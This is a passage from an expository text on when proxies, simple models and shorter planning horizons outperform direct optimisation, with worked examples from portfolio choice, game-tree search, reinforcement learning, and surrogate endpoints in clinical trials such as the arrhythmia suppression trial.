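The expected value is 1 for ordering hats and 2 for ordering T-shirts. If the stallholder merges the sunny and wet states and considers only whether the market will open, he values a day of selling hats at 5, because half of all days are sunny. Hats then seem to be worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and T-shirts 0.5 × 4 = 2, so he orders hats and loses 1 in expected value.

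The mistake was to give the consequence "a day of selling hats" the same value whether the market was open or closed. Merging the states did no harm by itself. If he had valued hats at 2, their average on market days, the small world would have given 1 and 2, the same as the full calculation.

Savage's consistency condition rules out this mistake by requiring the gap between the average values of any two consequences to be the same in every state of the small world. This example violates the condition because selling hats is worth 2 less than selling T-shirts when the market is open, but would be worth 4 more when it is closed.

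Savage himself stated the condition in terms of probabilities. The probabilities implied by the agent's choices in the small world must equal those in the larger one. The two versions agree as long as the small-world choices obey his axioms. If two states are equally likely, but every gap is twice as large in the first, the agent's choices will look consistent but will imply a probability of 2/3 for the first state. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled this way, though he admitted he could not give a practical test for it.

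Quiggin (2008) gives conditions under which a small world is adequate for agents who gradually become aware of things they had not considered. Roughly, their beliefs and preferences must separate what they are aware of from what they are not. The stallholder's don't, and he can't discover this without thinking about the weather, which he wanted to leave out. But a record of past sales on market days would give him the right averages without any theory of the weather.

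### Bias and variance

More detail would have helped the stallholder because he knew the extra probabilities. An agent who has to estimate them from data may do better with a cruder model.

Let θ be an unknown quantity, θ̂ an estimate of it, and θ̄ the average of θ̂ over all the samples the agent might have drawn. The error θ̂ − θ is the sum of θ̂ − θ̄ and θ̄ − θ. If we square this sum and average over samples, the cross term vanishes, because θ̂ − θ̄ averages zero. This leaves

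E(θ̂ − θ)² = (θ̄ − θ)² + E(θ̂ − θ̄)²

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. A rule that uses a fixed number regardless of the data has no variance, so it has a lower expected error whenever its squared bias is smaller than the variance of the alternative.

Suppose a share's return averages 0.6% a month with a standard deviation of 5%. An investor who always assumes an average of 0.5% has a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. The average of n months of returns has a variance of 25/n, so it becomes more accurate than the assumption only after 2,500 months, or about 208 years. With ten years of data, its typical error is 0.46 percentage points, more than four times that of the assumption. If the assumption were wrong by a full percentage point, the average would become more accurate after 25 months.

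### Equal-weight portfolios

The best-known test of this trade-off compares ways of dividing money among investments. In 1952, Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the portfolio with the best combination of average return and variance, given the averages, variances and correlations of the assets' returns. An investor who uses equal weights puts 1/N of the money in each of N assets.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) reports that equal weights are very hard to beat. An earlier draft, *1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), describes how equal weights were compared with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns, including those of American industries, national stock indexes, and portfolios of companies grouped by size and book value. The models included Markowitz's original method and versions designed to cope with estimation error by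 shrinking the estimates, forbidding short sales, ignoring average returns or mixing several portfolios. Each month, DeMiguel and colleagues set each model's weights using returns from the previous 60 or 120 months, then recorded the next month's return.

They measured performance mainly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. The table gives monthly ratios for Markowitz's original method with 120-month windows.

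| Data | Equal weights | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| American sectors | 0.188 | 0.385 | 0.079 |
| National indexes | 0.128 | 0.209 | −0.072 |
| Size and value portfolios, plus four factors | 0.175 | 0.536 | −0.003 |

Optimising with hindsight would have roughly doubled or tripled the Sharpe ratio in two of these cases, but in practice optimising did worse than equal weights on every dataset. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weights, and most required far more trading. The versions that ignored average returns and forbade short sales were among the best. One of them had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in four of the six datasets reported, though the difference was statistically significant in only one.

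DeMiguel and colleagues illustrate the problem with two assets that both have an average return of 8%, a standard deviation of 20%, and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money in that asset and −535% in the other, by selling it short. The investor expects a return of 14.4% but gets 8%, the same as with equal weights, and the standard deviation rises from 20% to 26%. An error of one percentage point in the estimate leads to a shortfall of 6.4 points because, when two assets are nearly identical, the formula takes very large positions based on a small difference in their estimated returns.

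### How much data the optimiser needs

The bias-variance trade-off also determines how much data optimising needs before it outperforms a proven procedure. Suppose an investor's utility is the average return minus r/2 times the variance, where r is risk aversion. The best amount to hold of a single asset with average return μ (above the risk-free rate) and variance σ² is μ/(rσ²). An investor who uses an estimate μ̂ instead of μ loses (μ̂ − μ)²/(2rσ²) in utility. If the estimate is an average over M months, its error variance is σ²/M, so the expected loss is 1/(2rM). For N assets with known variances and correlations, the expected loss is N/(2rM).

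Equal weights involve no such estimates, but are usually not the best weights. If S* is the Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and Sₑ that of the equal-weight one, this bias loses (S*² − Sₑ²)/(2r), assuming that the investor puts the right total amount into the risky assets. Equal weights are therefore better on average when

S*² − Sₑ² < N/M

For the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues use monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12. The left side is then 0.0081, so with 25 assets M must be at least 25/0.0081, or about 3,100 months. With 50 assets, M must be twice as large. Estimating variances and correlations as well requires slightly more months. The published estimates are about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50.

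These numbers depend heavily on how good equal weights are. If the Sharpe ratio is 0.40 for the optimal portfolio and 0.20 for equal weights, optimising across 25 assets requires only a little over 200 months of data. In a simulated market where the ratios were 0.1477 and 0.1447, it would require more than 29,000 months, but an investor would have almost nothing to gain by optimising.

### The defence of optimisation

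Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that the inputs were at fault. Averages over five or ten years often imply expectations that no sensible investor would hold. When they used much longer samples, or simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2025) upholds that conclusion.

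This is less of a disagreement than it seems, because assuming a plausible return instead of estimating one also introduces some bias to remove estimation variance. For example, if an investor assumes that all assets have the same average return, Markowitz's method produces the minimum-variance portfolio, which is from the family that did best in the original comparison. The reply does show that the results are evidence against one way of estimating returns, and much weaker evidence against optimising with other information.

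*In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, by Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, similarly finds that investors with even modest forecasting skill gain substantially from optimising, and gain more when they consider more assets. Each extra asset adds another estimation error, but it also gives a skilled investor another chance to profit from a forecast.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023 and subtracted trading costs. Again no method beat equal weights on every dataset and measure, though more methods beat them on some datasets than in the original study. Markowitz's original method now had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights on the size and value portfolios with four factors (0.42 against 0.19), but a lower one on industry portfolios (0.06 against 0.22). To benefit from the method,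 an investor would have needed to know in advance on which kind of dataset it would do better.

The choice of tests can also make new methods look better than they are. Li notes in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N* that the 2009 result led to a series of studies trying to develop better optimising methods. Researchers who develop methods on the same few datasets will tend to keep the methods that happen to suit those datasets, which is another example of the optimizer's curse.

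### Unit weights

Psychologists found the same effect in prediction thirty years earlier. Regression can predict students' later grades from several test scores by finding the weights that best fit past students. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that equal weights often work well too, once the predictors are on a common scale and point in the right direction. His evidence showed that even these crude formulas predicted better than expert intuition.

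One of Dawes's examples predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that the result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples, and that later small studies agreed. Dawes also described how unit weights helped decide which bullet the Denver police should use. That case concerns values more than forecasts, since the weights represent how much each property of a bullet should count.

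Equal weights can predict almost as well as the best weights, and the difference is easy to calculate. Suppose k predictors are uncorrelated, and predictor i has a correlation of rᵢ with the outcome. The best weights are proportional to these correlations and give predictions with a correlation of √(Σrᵢ²) with the outcome. Equal weights give a correlation of Σrᵢ/√k.

| Correlations of the predictors with the outcome | Best weights | Equal weights |
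|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

In the first row, equal weights are only 2% worse than perfect ones. A regression has to estimate its weights, so it would need roughly 50 past cases before we could expect it to do better than equal weights on new ones. The other rows are less favourable to equal weights, because one predictor is useless or far more informative than the rest.

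Collins, in *Model complexity*, attributes the success of equal weights largely to the bias-variance trade-off. But the formula still relies on a good deal of knowledge, since somebody had to know that arguments matter and count against happiness. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's summary of the method, which begins with choosing scores that have some validity for the outcome. An agent who doesn't know which predictors are relevant cannot rely on equal weights to make up for it.

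### When looking further ahead makes a move worse

A chess program can rarely search to the end of the game, so it looks a certain number of moves ahead, gives each position it reaches a rough score, and works backwards. It assumes that it will choose the highest score on its turns and that its opponent will choose the lowest. This method is called minimax search. Programmers found that deeper search led to better play, and they expected theory to confirm this.

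Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found mathematical models in which deeper search gave less reliable results. Beal showed that scores worked back from deeper positions were somewhat less trustworthy than direct scores of the current position, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pathology*. Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) described an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes decisions "more and more random". Judea Pearl analysed the effect further in 1983.

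In a game with two possible moves in every position, call a position won if the player to move can force a win, and lost otherwise. A position is lost only if both moves let the opponent force a win. Suppose the positions at each level are won independently with probability p. For p to be the same at every level, it must equal 1 − p², so p is about 0.62.

The program's scoring rule mistakes a won position for a lost one with probability a, and a lost position for a won one with probability b. One level higher, these probabilities become approximately

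b′ = 1 − (1 − a)² ≈ 2a

a′ ≈ 2(1 − p) × b ≈ 0.76b

The first formula applies to a lost position, which has two won positions below it. Mistaking either of them for a lost one makes the position above look won. The second applies to won positions, 76% of which have exactly one lost position below them. Mistaking that one for a won position usually makes the position above look lost. If the scoring rule is no more accurate for deeper positions, looking two levels further therefore multiplies small errors by about 2 × 0.76 ≈ 1.53.

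Suppose the program must choose between one winning and one losing move. If it tosses a coin when they look equally good, it picks the winning one with probability 1 − (a + b)/2. The middle column below uses the exact formulas, starting with an error rate of 10%.

| Levels searched below each move | Positions independent | All positions below a move have the same winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
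| 2 | 86% | 97% |
| 4 | 81% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |

In the last column, a winning move wins and a losing move loses however the players continue. A two-level search therefore estimates the same result four times, and deeper search works like a vote among many independent estimates. A winning move looks like a losing one only if the program misjudges both positions that follow either of the opponent's two replies (probability 1 − (1 − 0.1²)² ≈ 2%). A losing move looks like a winning one only if the program misjudges at least one position after each reply (probability (1 − 0.9²)² ≈ 3.6%).

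Chess is somewhere between these extremes, but neighbouring positions usually have similar values. A player who is a queen ahead is still ahead after most sensible moves. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, combined earlier explanations into three factors: how similar nearby positions are, how many moves each position allows, and how many different scores the program can give. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) emphasises the scores and shows that a suitable model of errors in real-valued scores is enough to remove the effect. In the calculation above, the program could only judge a position as won or lost, so both explanations may be right.

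Zuckerman et al. report that in popular games such as chess and checkers, deeper search has almost always produced better players. Programmers have tested deep search in chess by playing games, so the theory is no reason to distrust it there. The theory matters more for unfamiliar problems, where nobody has checked that looking further ahead helps. Later researchers constructed games that share some properties of chess, and in these games Monte Carlo tree search, a newer method that samples possible continuations, makes worse decisions when it searches more.

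### Planning with a shorter horizon

Minimax search goes wrong in these models because of errors in the scores, even though the program knows the rules of the game perfectly. An agent that must learn the rules from experience has another reason not to look too far ahead.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that make a series of decisions. Each action brings a reward and moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that the agent estimates from data. The agent multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ for every step it lies in the future, so it plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. True value uses a fixed discount factor, such as 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps. If the agent plans with a smaller factor, it maximises a proxy that gives too little weight to the future.

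With a lower discount factor, fewer policies can look optimal. At a discount factor of zero, the agent takes the highest immediate reward, so if there are no ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever transition probabilities the agent estimates. With 10 states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and when the discount factor is close enough to one, at least 256 of them could be optimal, each under some set of transition probabilities. With so many candidates, the agent is likely to pick one that looks better than it is because of errors in its model.

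Jiang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss. Let H be the true horizon, h the planning horizon, R the largest possible reward and n the number of observations of each action in each state. With high probability, the loss is at most

R × (H − h + 2ch²)

where c shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. H − h reflects the rewards that the agent ignores, and 2ch² the errors in its model. If we treat c as a constant, the limit is lowest at h = 1/(4c), so four times as much data justifies looking about twice as far ahead. For example, when c is 0.05 the best horizon is 5 steps, and when c is 0.025 it is 10.

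The formula is very loose, so it is only a guide to the direction. With H = 100 and c = 0.05, the limit is never below 97.5R, while no policy can earn more than 100R in total.

In experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and two actions, and gave agents between 5 and 50 short sequences of experience. The true discount factor was 0.99, but the best one for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of two or three steps. This best value rose as the agents got more data. Agents could choose it well by cross-validation, planning with part of their data and testing the plan on the rest.

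Such short horizons probably work partly because the problems are random. Each action can lead to any of five of the ten states, so its effects soon fade, and an agent loses little by ignoring them. In a maze with a single reward at the far end, an agent that looked only two steps ahead would wander aimlessly. A follow-up, *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identifies features of the rewards and transitions that limit how much an agent with an accurate model can lose by using a short horizon. Other researchers have since proposed varying the horizon from state to state, so that the agent looks further ahead where its model is more accurate.

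A short horizon can help even when the agent's model is correct, if the agent has too little time to use it fully. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, on a benchmark whose episodes last hundreds of steps. With 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 sampled sequences per decision, the best planning depth was always intermediate within a range of 20 steps, and it increased with the number of samples. Planning less far ahead took less computing time and also earned more reward.

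### Giving a limited agent a different goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an artificial agent with limited memory, foresight or modelling ability may serve its designer's goal better by maximising something other than that goal.

In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer wants it to eat as many as possible. As soon as it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor, but the bird can't see a worm until it gets there. The bird learns a model of its surroundings and plans far ahead, but doesn't remember which corridors it has already checked.

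| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Maximises worms eaten | 0.009 |
| Maximises the designed reward | 74.5 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 115.3 |

The agent that maximised true value in its own faulty model did about 700 times worse than one that acted at random. A likely reason is that it kept returning to where it had found food, although the next worm always appears somewhere else. The designed reward gave a small weight to eating and a much larger one to actions that the bird had not recently taken in the same place. With this reward, the bird kept moving from corridor to corridor and ate about 65% as many worms as an agent that had the memory it lacked.

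In a related experiment, the bird could always see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The designed reward helped most at intermediate planning depths, where it was sometimes worth more than two extra steps of planning. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, no other reward could improve on maximising worms eaten.

Sorg and colleagues also tested whether a designed reward works outside the environment it was designed for. In one environment, the bird couldn't tell apart two neighbouring locations in a dark room, and in another, a fan blew it away from its food. For each, they designed a reward that encouraged the bird to avoid places it could not predict well. In the windy environment, the bird ate 78 worms per 1,000 steps with the reward designed for the dark room, compared with 81 with the reward designed for the windy environment and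 34 when it tried to maximise worms eaten. This is encouraging, although the two environments are small and rather similar.

They found the designed rewards by simulating many candidates in the environment and counting the worms. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, a later paper on learning such rewards automatically, points out that this exhaustive search does not scale to larger problems. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh proposed improving the reward gradually while the agent runs. All these methods judge a candidate reward by how well an agent using it serves the designer's original goal, so they only work if the designer can measure that goal, at least in simulation.

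## Surrogate outcomes chosen on evidence

Researchers can judge a simulated bird's reward function quickly by counting worms, but a doctor who wants to know whether a drug prolongs life may have to wait many years. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that in trials for early breast cancer with high levels of the protein HER2, about 6 years pass before a fifth of patients have relapsed or died, and about 13 before a fifth have died. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can therefore finish in about half the time.

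A surrogate outcome is an earlier measure that researchers use as a proxy for the final outcome because it is quicker, cheaper or less noisy. They usually have evidence that patients who do better on the surrogate also do better in the end, but that evidence is not enough to show that improving the surrogate helps patients.

### The arrhythmia trial

Many survivors of a heart attack have extra beats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) says that these beats are a risk factor for cardiac death, and that irregular rhythms predict it independently of how weak the heart is. Doctors often prescribed drugs that could suppress the beats. Trials in the 1970s and 1980s tested whether this improved outcomes, but they were too small to be conclusive, according to Wiki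 Journal Club. Prescribing the drugs was therefore not a proven procedure, because there was good evidence that they suppressed irregular beats but no reliable evidence about their effect on deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987, according to the registry entry hosted by Veeva. The investigators first tried the drugs openly on each patient and kept only the patients whose irregular beats a drug could suppress. They then randomly assigned each of these patients to that drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which.

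NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The difference is four times its standard error and amounts to one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests, which the drugs should have prevented, occurred in 5.7% of patients on the drugs and 2.2% of those on placebo.

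The investigators had stopped both drugs in April 1989. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, by Pratt and Moye, reports that the rate of arrhythmic death was then 3.6 times as high on the drugs as on placebo. The final figures give a ratio of about 2.6. Some decline was likely, because a trial that stops on an extreme interim result tends to overstate the effect. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, and tried to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias. They also stopped that part early, in August 1991, because of excess deaths.

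### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians speak of a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the arrhythmia drugs as its example and adds that standard tests of a surrogate do not rule out the paradox.

Suppose 20% of patients on placebo have few irregular beats, and a drug raises this share to 80%. The drug also adds 6 percentage points to every patient's risk of death through some other effect on the heart.

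| | Placebo | Drug, if it only suppressed beats | Drug, with the added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with few irregular beats | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Deaths among patients with few | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Deaths among patients with many | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Deaths among all patients | 8.4% | 3.6% | 9.6% |

Patients with few irregular beats die less often in every column. The same is true if we pool equal numbers from the drug and placebo groups: 6.8% of patients with few irregular beats die, compared with 11.2% of the others. A researcher who studied beats and deaths without looking at who took the drug would find that the beats predict death well and see no sign of a problem. Suppressing the beats prevents 4.8 deaths per 100 patients, so the drug causes more deaths than it prevents once its added risk exceeds 4.8 percentage points.

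In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that this surrogate fails. For an outcome V, a surrogate S and a treatment T, it requires

P(V given S and T) = P(V given S)

Once we know a patient's surrogate outcome, also knowing which treatment the patient received must not help us predict the true outcome. In the table it helps a lot, since patients with few irregular beats have a 2% risk on placebo and an 8% risk on the drug.

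Like this direct effect, a hidden cause that affects both the surrogate and the outcome can break the criterion. Suppose half the patients have badly damaged hearts. Of these, 90% have irregular heartbeats and 10% die, compared with 10% and 2% of the other patients. The irregular beats themselves do no harm. Then 9.2% of patients with irregular beats die, but only 2.8% of those without. A drug that abolished the beats would save nobody, although it might seem likely to cut deaths from 6% to 2.8%. This is causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) gives conditions that together guarantee Prentice's criterion: the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and no unmeasured factor affects both the outcome and either the treatment or the surrogate.

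The third problem, which Buyse and colleagues consider arguably the most important, is that doctors see the surrogate and change the treatment because of it. Suppose 90% of patients survive if their tumour disappears, and 70% if it doesn't. A new drug that makes 50% of tumours disappear instead of 30% should then raise survival from 76% to 80%. But if doctors give every patient with a remaining tumour a second therapy that raises their survival to 90%, overall survival will be 90% with either drug. The surrogate is then useless for comparing the drugs, although doctors can still use it to identify who needs the second therapy.

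### Evidence from many trials

To find out whether a treatment's effect on a surrogate predicts its effect on a final outcome such as survival, researchers need several randomised trials that measured both. They plot each comparison of treatments as one point on a graph, with the effect on the surrogate on one axis and the effect on the final outcome on the other. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on the final outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. Buyse and colleagues report this figure for several cancers.

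| Setting | Surrogate | Final outcome | Trials | R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | No cancer left at surgery | Survival without relapse or progression | 12 | 0.03 (0–0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Survival without relapse | Survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | Survival without progression | Survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
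| Advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | Survival without progression | Survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |

The first surrogate strongly predicts how a patient will fare. Patients with no cancer left at surgery had a 56% lower rate of relapse, progression or death than the others. But drugs that increased the share of such patients did not reliably improve later outcomes, so a company could not use the surrogate to show that its drug was better. Critics of the analysis point out that it covered only 12 trials, mixed different types of breast cancer and compared very different treatments. These limitations might explain why it found no relationship between a drug's effect on the surrogate and its effect on later outcomes, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

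The second surrogate worked well. It roughly halves the time a trial needs and captures most of the difference in survival between treatments. But the analysis used only 11 comparisons and left out one outlying trial, so the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 21,480 patients.

In colorectal cancer, the relationship between the surrogate and survival was much closer when patients whose disease had progressed could receive only fluorouracil-based drugs. Better treatments after progression probably weakened it. A surrogate can therefore lose its value when other treatments improve. A drug that works in a new way may also have direct effects that earlier trials could not have shown. For most advanced solid tumours that researchers have examined in this way, neither tumour shrinkage nor progression-free survival has been an acceptable surrogate for overall survival.

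The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the first surrogate in the table for accelerated approval, but requires evidence on long-term outcomes before full approval. Buyse and colleagues find this ambiguous, because nobody has shown that the surrogate predicts treatment effects, but the requirement does ensure that someone eventually checks the long-term outcomes.

### The adopt-or-reject calculation

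Whether an imperfect surrogate is good enough depends on the alternatives. Suppose an organisation must decide whether to replace its procedure with a new option. Let V now be the option's gain over the procedure, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The organisation gets an estimate U of V. It adopts the option if U is positive, and otherwise keeps the procedure and gains 0.

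If U and V are jointly normal with means of 0 and correlation ρ, an option whose estimate is z standard deviations above zero has an expected gain of ρz. The organisation collects this only when z is positive. Averaging over all cases gives

Expected gain = ρ × ∫₀^∞ z φ(z) dz = ρ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40ρ

where φ is the standard normal density. If the estimate's error is independent of V and has standard deviation σ, ρ is 1/√(1 + σ²), as before.

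| What the organisation measures | Correlation with V | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| V exactly | 1 | 0.40 |
| The final outcome, with noise of 3 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| A surrogate, with a total error of 1 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| A surrogate whose correlation turns negative in use | −0.2 | −0.08 |

The surrogate yields more than twice as much as the direct measure. The organisation would need nine times as much data to match it by measuring the final outcome. But if the correlation falls to −0.2, the organisation would do better to keep its procedure every time.

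Because the gain is proportional to ρ, an organisation that is unsure of the correlation can use its average. If the correlation is −0.2 with probability q and 0.71 otherwise, the surrogate beats the direct measure when q is below 43%, and beats rejecting everything when q is below 78%. These thresholds are higher than many people would expect. However, the calculation counts each decision only once, so it omits the continuing harm from a bad option, which an organisation that watches only the surrogate may keep for years.

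The same formula works for the trial-level figures, because the correlation is the square root of R² if the relationship is positive. An R² of 0.46 gives a correlation of 0.68 and an expected gain of 0.27. An R² of 0.03 gives a correlation of 0.17 and an expected gain of 0.07, so the noisy measure of the final outcome would be better. Both gains are upper limits, because a new trial will also measure the effect on the surrogate with some error.

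The assumption that half of all new options are improvements is generous when the procedure is good. If the average option is 0.5 worse than the procedure, adopting every option with a positive estimate gives an expected gain of 0.08 with the surrogate and an expected loss of 0.09 with the direct measure. Applying shrinkage first would raise the expected gain with the surrogate to 0.10. With the direct measure, it would turn the loss into a gain of just under 0.01, because the organisation would then hardly ever adopt anything.

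### Judging predictions by welfare

The economist Charles Manski argues for judging all predictions by the decisions they lead to. Statisticians usually judge a prediction method by its statistical properties, and computer scientists by its accuracy on a test sample. Manski (2022), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, finds neither approach satisfactory when someone will use the predictions to choose a treatment.

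In his main example, a doctor either watches a patient or treats aggressively. Watching is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if the patient is ill. Aggressive treatment always removes the disease but has side effects, so it is worth a fixed amount u whether or not the patient is ill. If the chance of illness is p, watching is worth 1 − p on average, so the doctor should treat when p is above 1 − u.

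Suppose u is 0.9, so the threshold is 10%, and a patient's true risk is 12%. One model predicts 9% and another predicts 45%. The first is far more accurate, but it leads the doctor to watch the patient, which is worth 0.88. The second leads the doctor to treat, which is worth 0.9. Classification accuracy can mislead in the same way. If 20% of patients are ill, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is right 80% of the time and yields 0.8. A model that classifies everyone as ill is right only 20% of the time but yields 0.9.

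With two options, expected regret is the probability of choosing the worse one multiplied by the welfare lost by choosing it. Manski calculates this for every possible value of p and judges a method by the highest result, its maximum regret. With no data, treating everyone has a maximum regret of 0.1, which occurs if nobody is ill, and watching everyone has a maximum regret of 0.9. If the doctor has records of ten similar patients and treats when more than 10% of them were ill, regret is highest when the true risk, p, is about 22%. The doctor then makes the wrong choice 32% of the time, and each mistake loses 0.12, so maximum regret is 0.038.

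This criterion doesn't require a prior, which helps when nobody has a credible one, but it can give a lot of weight to a state that rarely occurs. Manski accepts that averaging over states may be appealing when there is a credible basis for the probabilities. An organisation with hundreds of past experiments often has such a basis, so the adopt-or-reject calculation suits it better.

### The surrogate index

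A school trial might measure mathematics, reading and attendance, with no obvious way to combine them. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine early outcomes by how well they predict the final one. They need two sets of data. The experiment records who received the treatment and their early outcomes, and a separate observational sample records early and final outcomes. The method has three steps:

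- In the observational sample, estimate the average final outcome for people with given early outcomes and background characteristics. This prediction is the surrogate index.
- Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
- Compare the average index of the treated and untreated groups.

In a linear model without background characteristics, the estimated long-term effect is found by multiplying the effect on each early outcome by its regression coefficient and adding the results. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra mathematics point is associated with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra reading point with a rate 0.3 percentage points higher, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

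The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random once we account for background characteristics. The early outcomes must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. And people with the same early outcomes and background must have the same distribution of final outcomes in both samples, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. We cannot test these assumptions with the two samples alone, because neither includes both the treatment and the final outcome.

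Athey and colleagues derive the size of the error when Prentice's criterion fails but the other assumptions hold. Let e be the share of people in the experiment who received the treatment, e(S) the share among people with surrogate value S, and D(S) the difference in final outcome between treated and untreated people with that value. The true effect minus the estimate is then the average of

D(S) × e(S)(1 − e(S)) / (e(1 − e))

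In the irregular-beats example with groups of equal size, e is 0.5, and e(S) is 0.8 for few beats and 0.2 for many. The fraction is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 in both cases. An index based on the pooled death rates of 6.8% and 11.2% predicts that the drug will prevent 2.64 deaths per 100 patients. The direct effect adds 6 points of risk, so the error is 6 × 0.64 = 3.84 and the drug actually causes 1.2 deaths per 100. Someone who didn't know the direct effect could still calculate the 0.64 and conclude that the drug does harm only if the direct effect adds more than 2.64/0.64, or about 4.1, points of risk.

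Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomised trial had found that the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average over nine years. They withheld the trial's long-term results and used 13,725 people from three other Californian sites as the observational sample.

| Quarters of early data | Early effect on employment, used as it stands | Surrogate index |
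|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme helped people find work quickly, but the advantage faded, so the early effect on employment overstated the average. It took more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of that average, while the index took only five. But a researcher without long-term results would not have known that six quarters were enough and three were not. Athey and colleagues propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that future evaluations of training programmes can rely on more than one success.

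By Manski's standard, the early effect was not necessarily a bad surrogate, since all the figures in the table are positive. If the programme were worth running for any gain above zero, every measure would have led to the right decision. The early effect would have led to the wrong decision if the programme needed a gain of, say, 9 points to justify its budget.

Hidden causes that affect both the early outcomes and the final one can mislead a surrogate index, even when the treatment works entirely through the early outcomes. Suppose each extra hour of viewing raises a video service's customer retention by 1 point and each extra annoyance lowers it by 3. People with a lot of free time watch more and also stay longer, so in past data an extra hour appears to add 3 points. A change that brings 2 hours and 1 annoyance then appears to raise retention by 3 points but actually lowers it by 1. *Nonparametric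 Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how hidden causes can produce the surrogate paradox in this way, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) offers another version of the index for such cases.

In business, the surrogate index has sometimes done better than maximising an early result. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target by their revenue over 18 months. A policy that maximised revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the status quo. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue.

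### Choosing proxy metrics from past experiments

Large online platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year. Most last a few weeks at most, but the platforms care about results over many months. Their past experiments give them direct evidence of which early measures, or proxy metrics, predict the long-term effect of a change.

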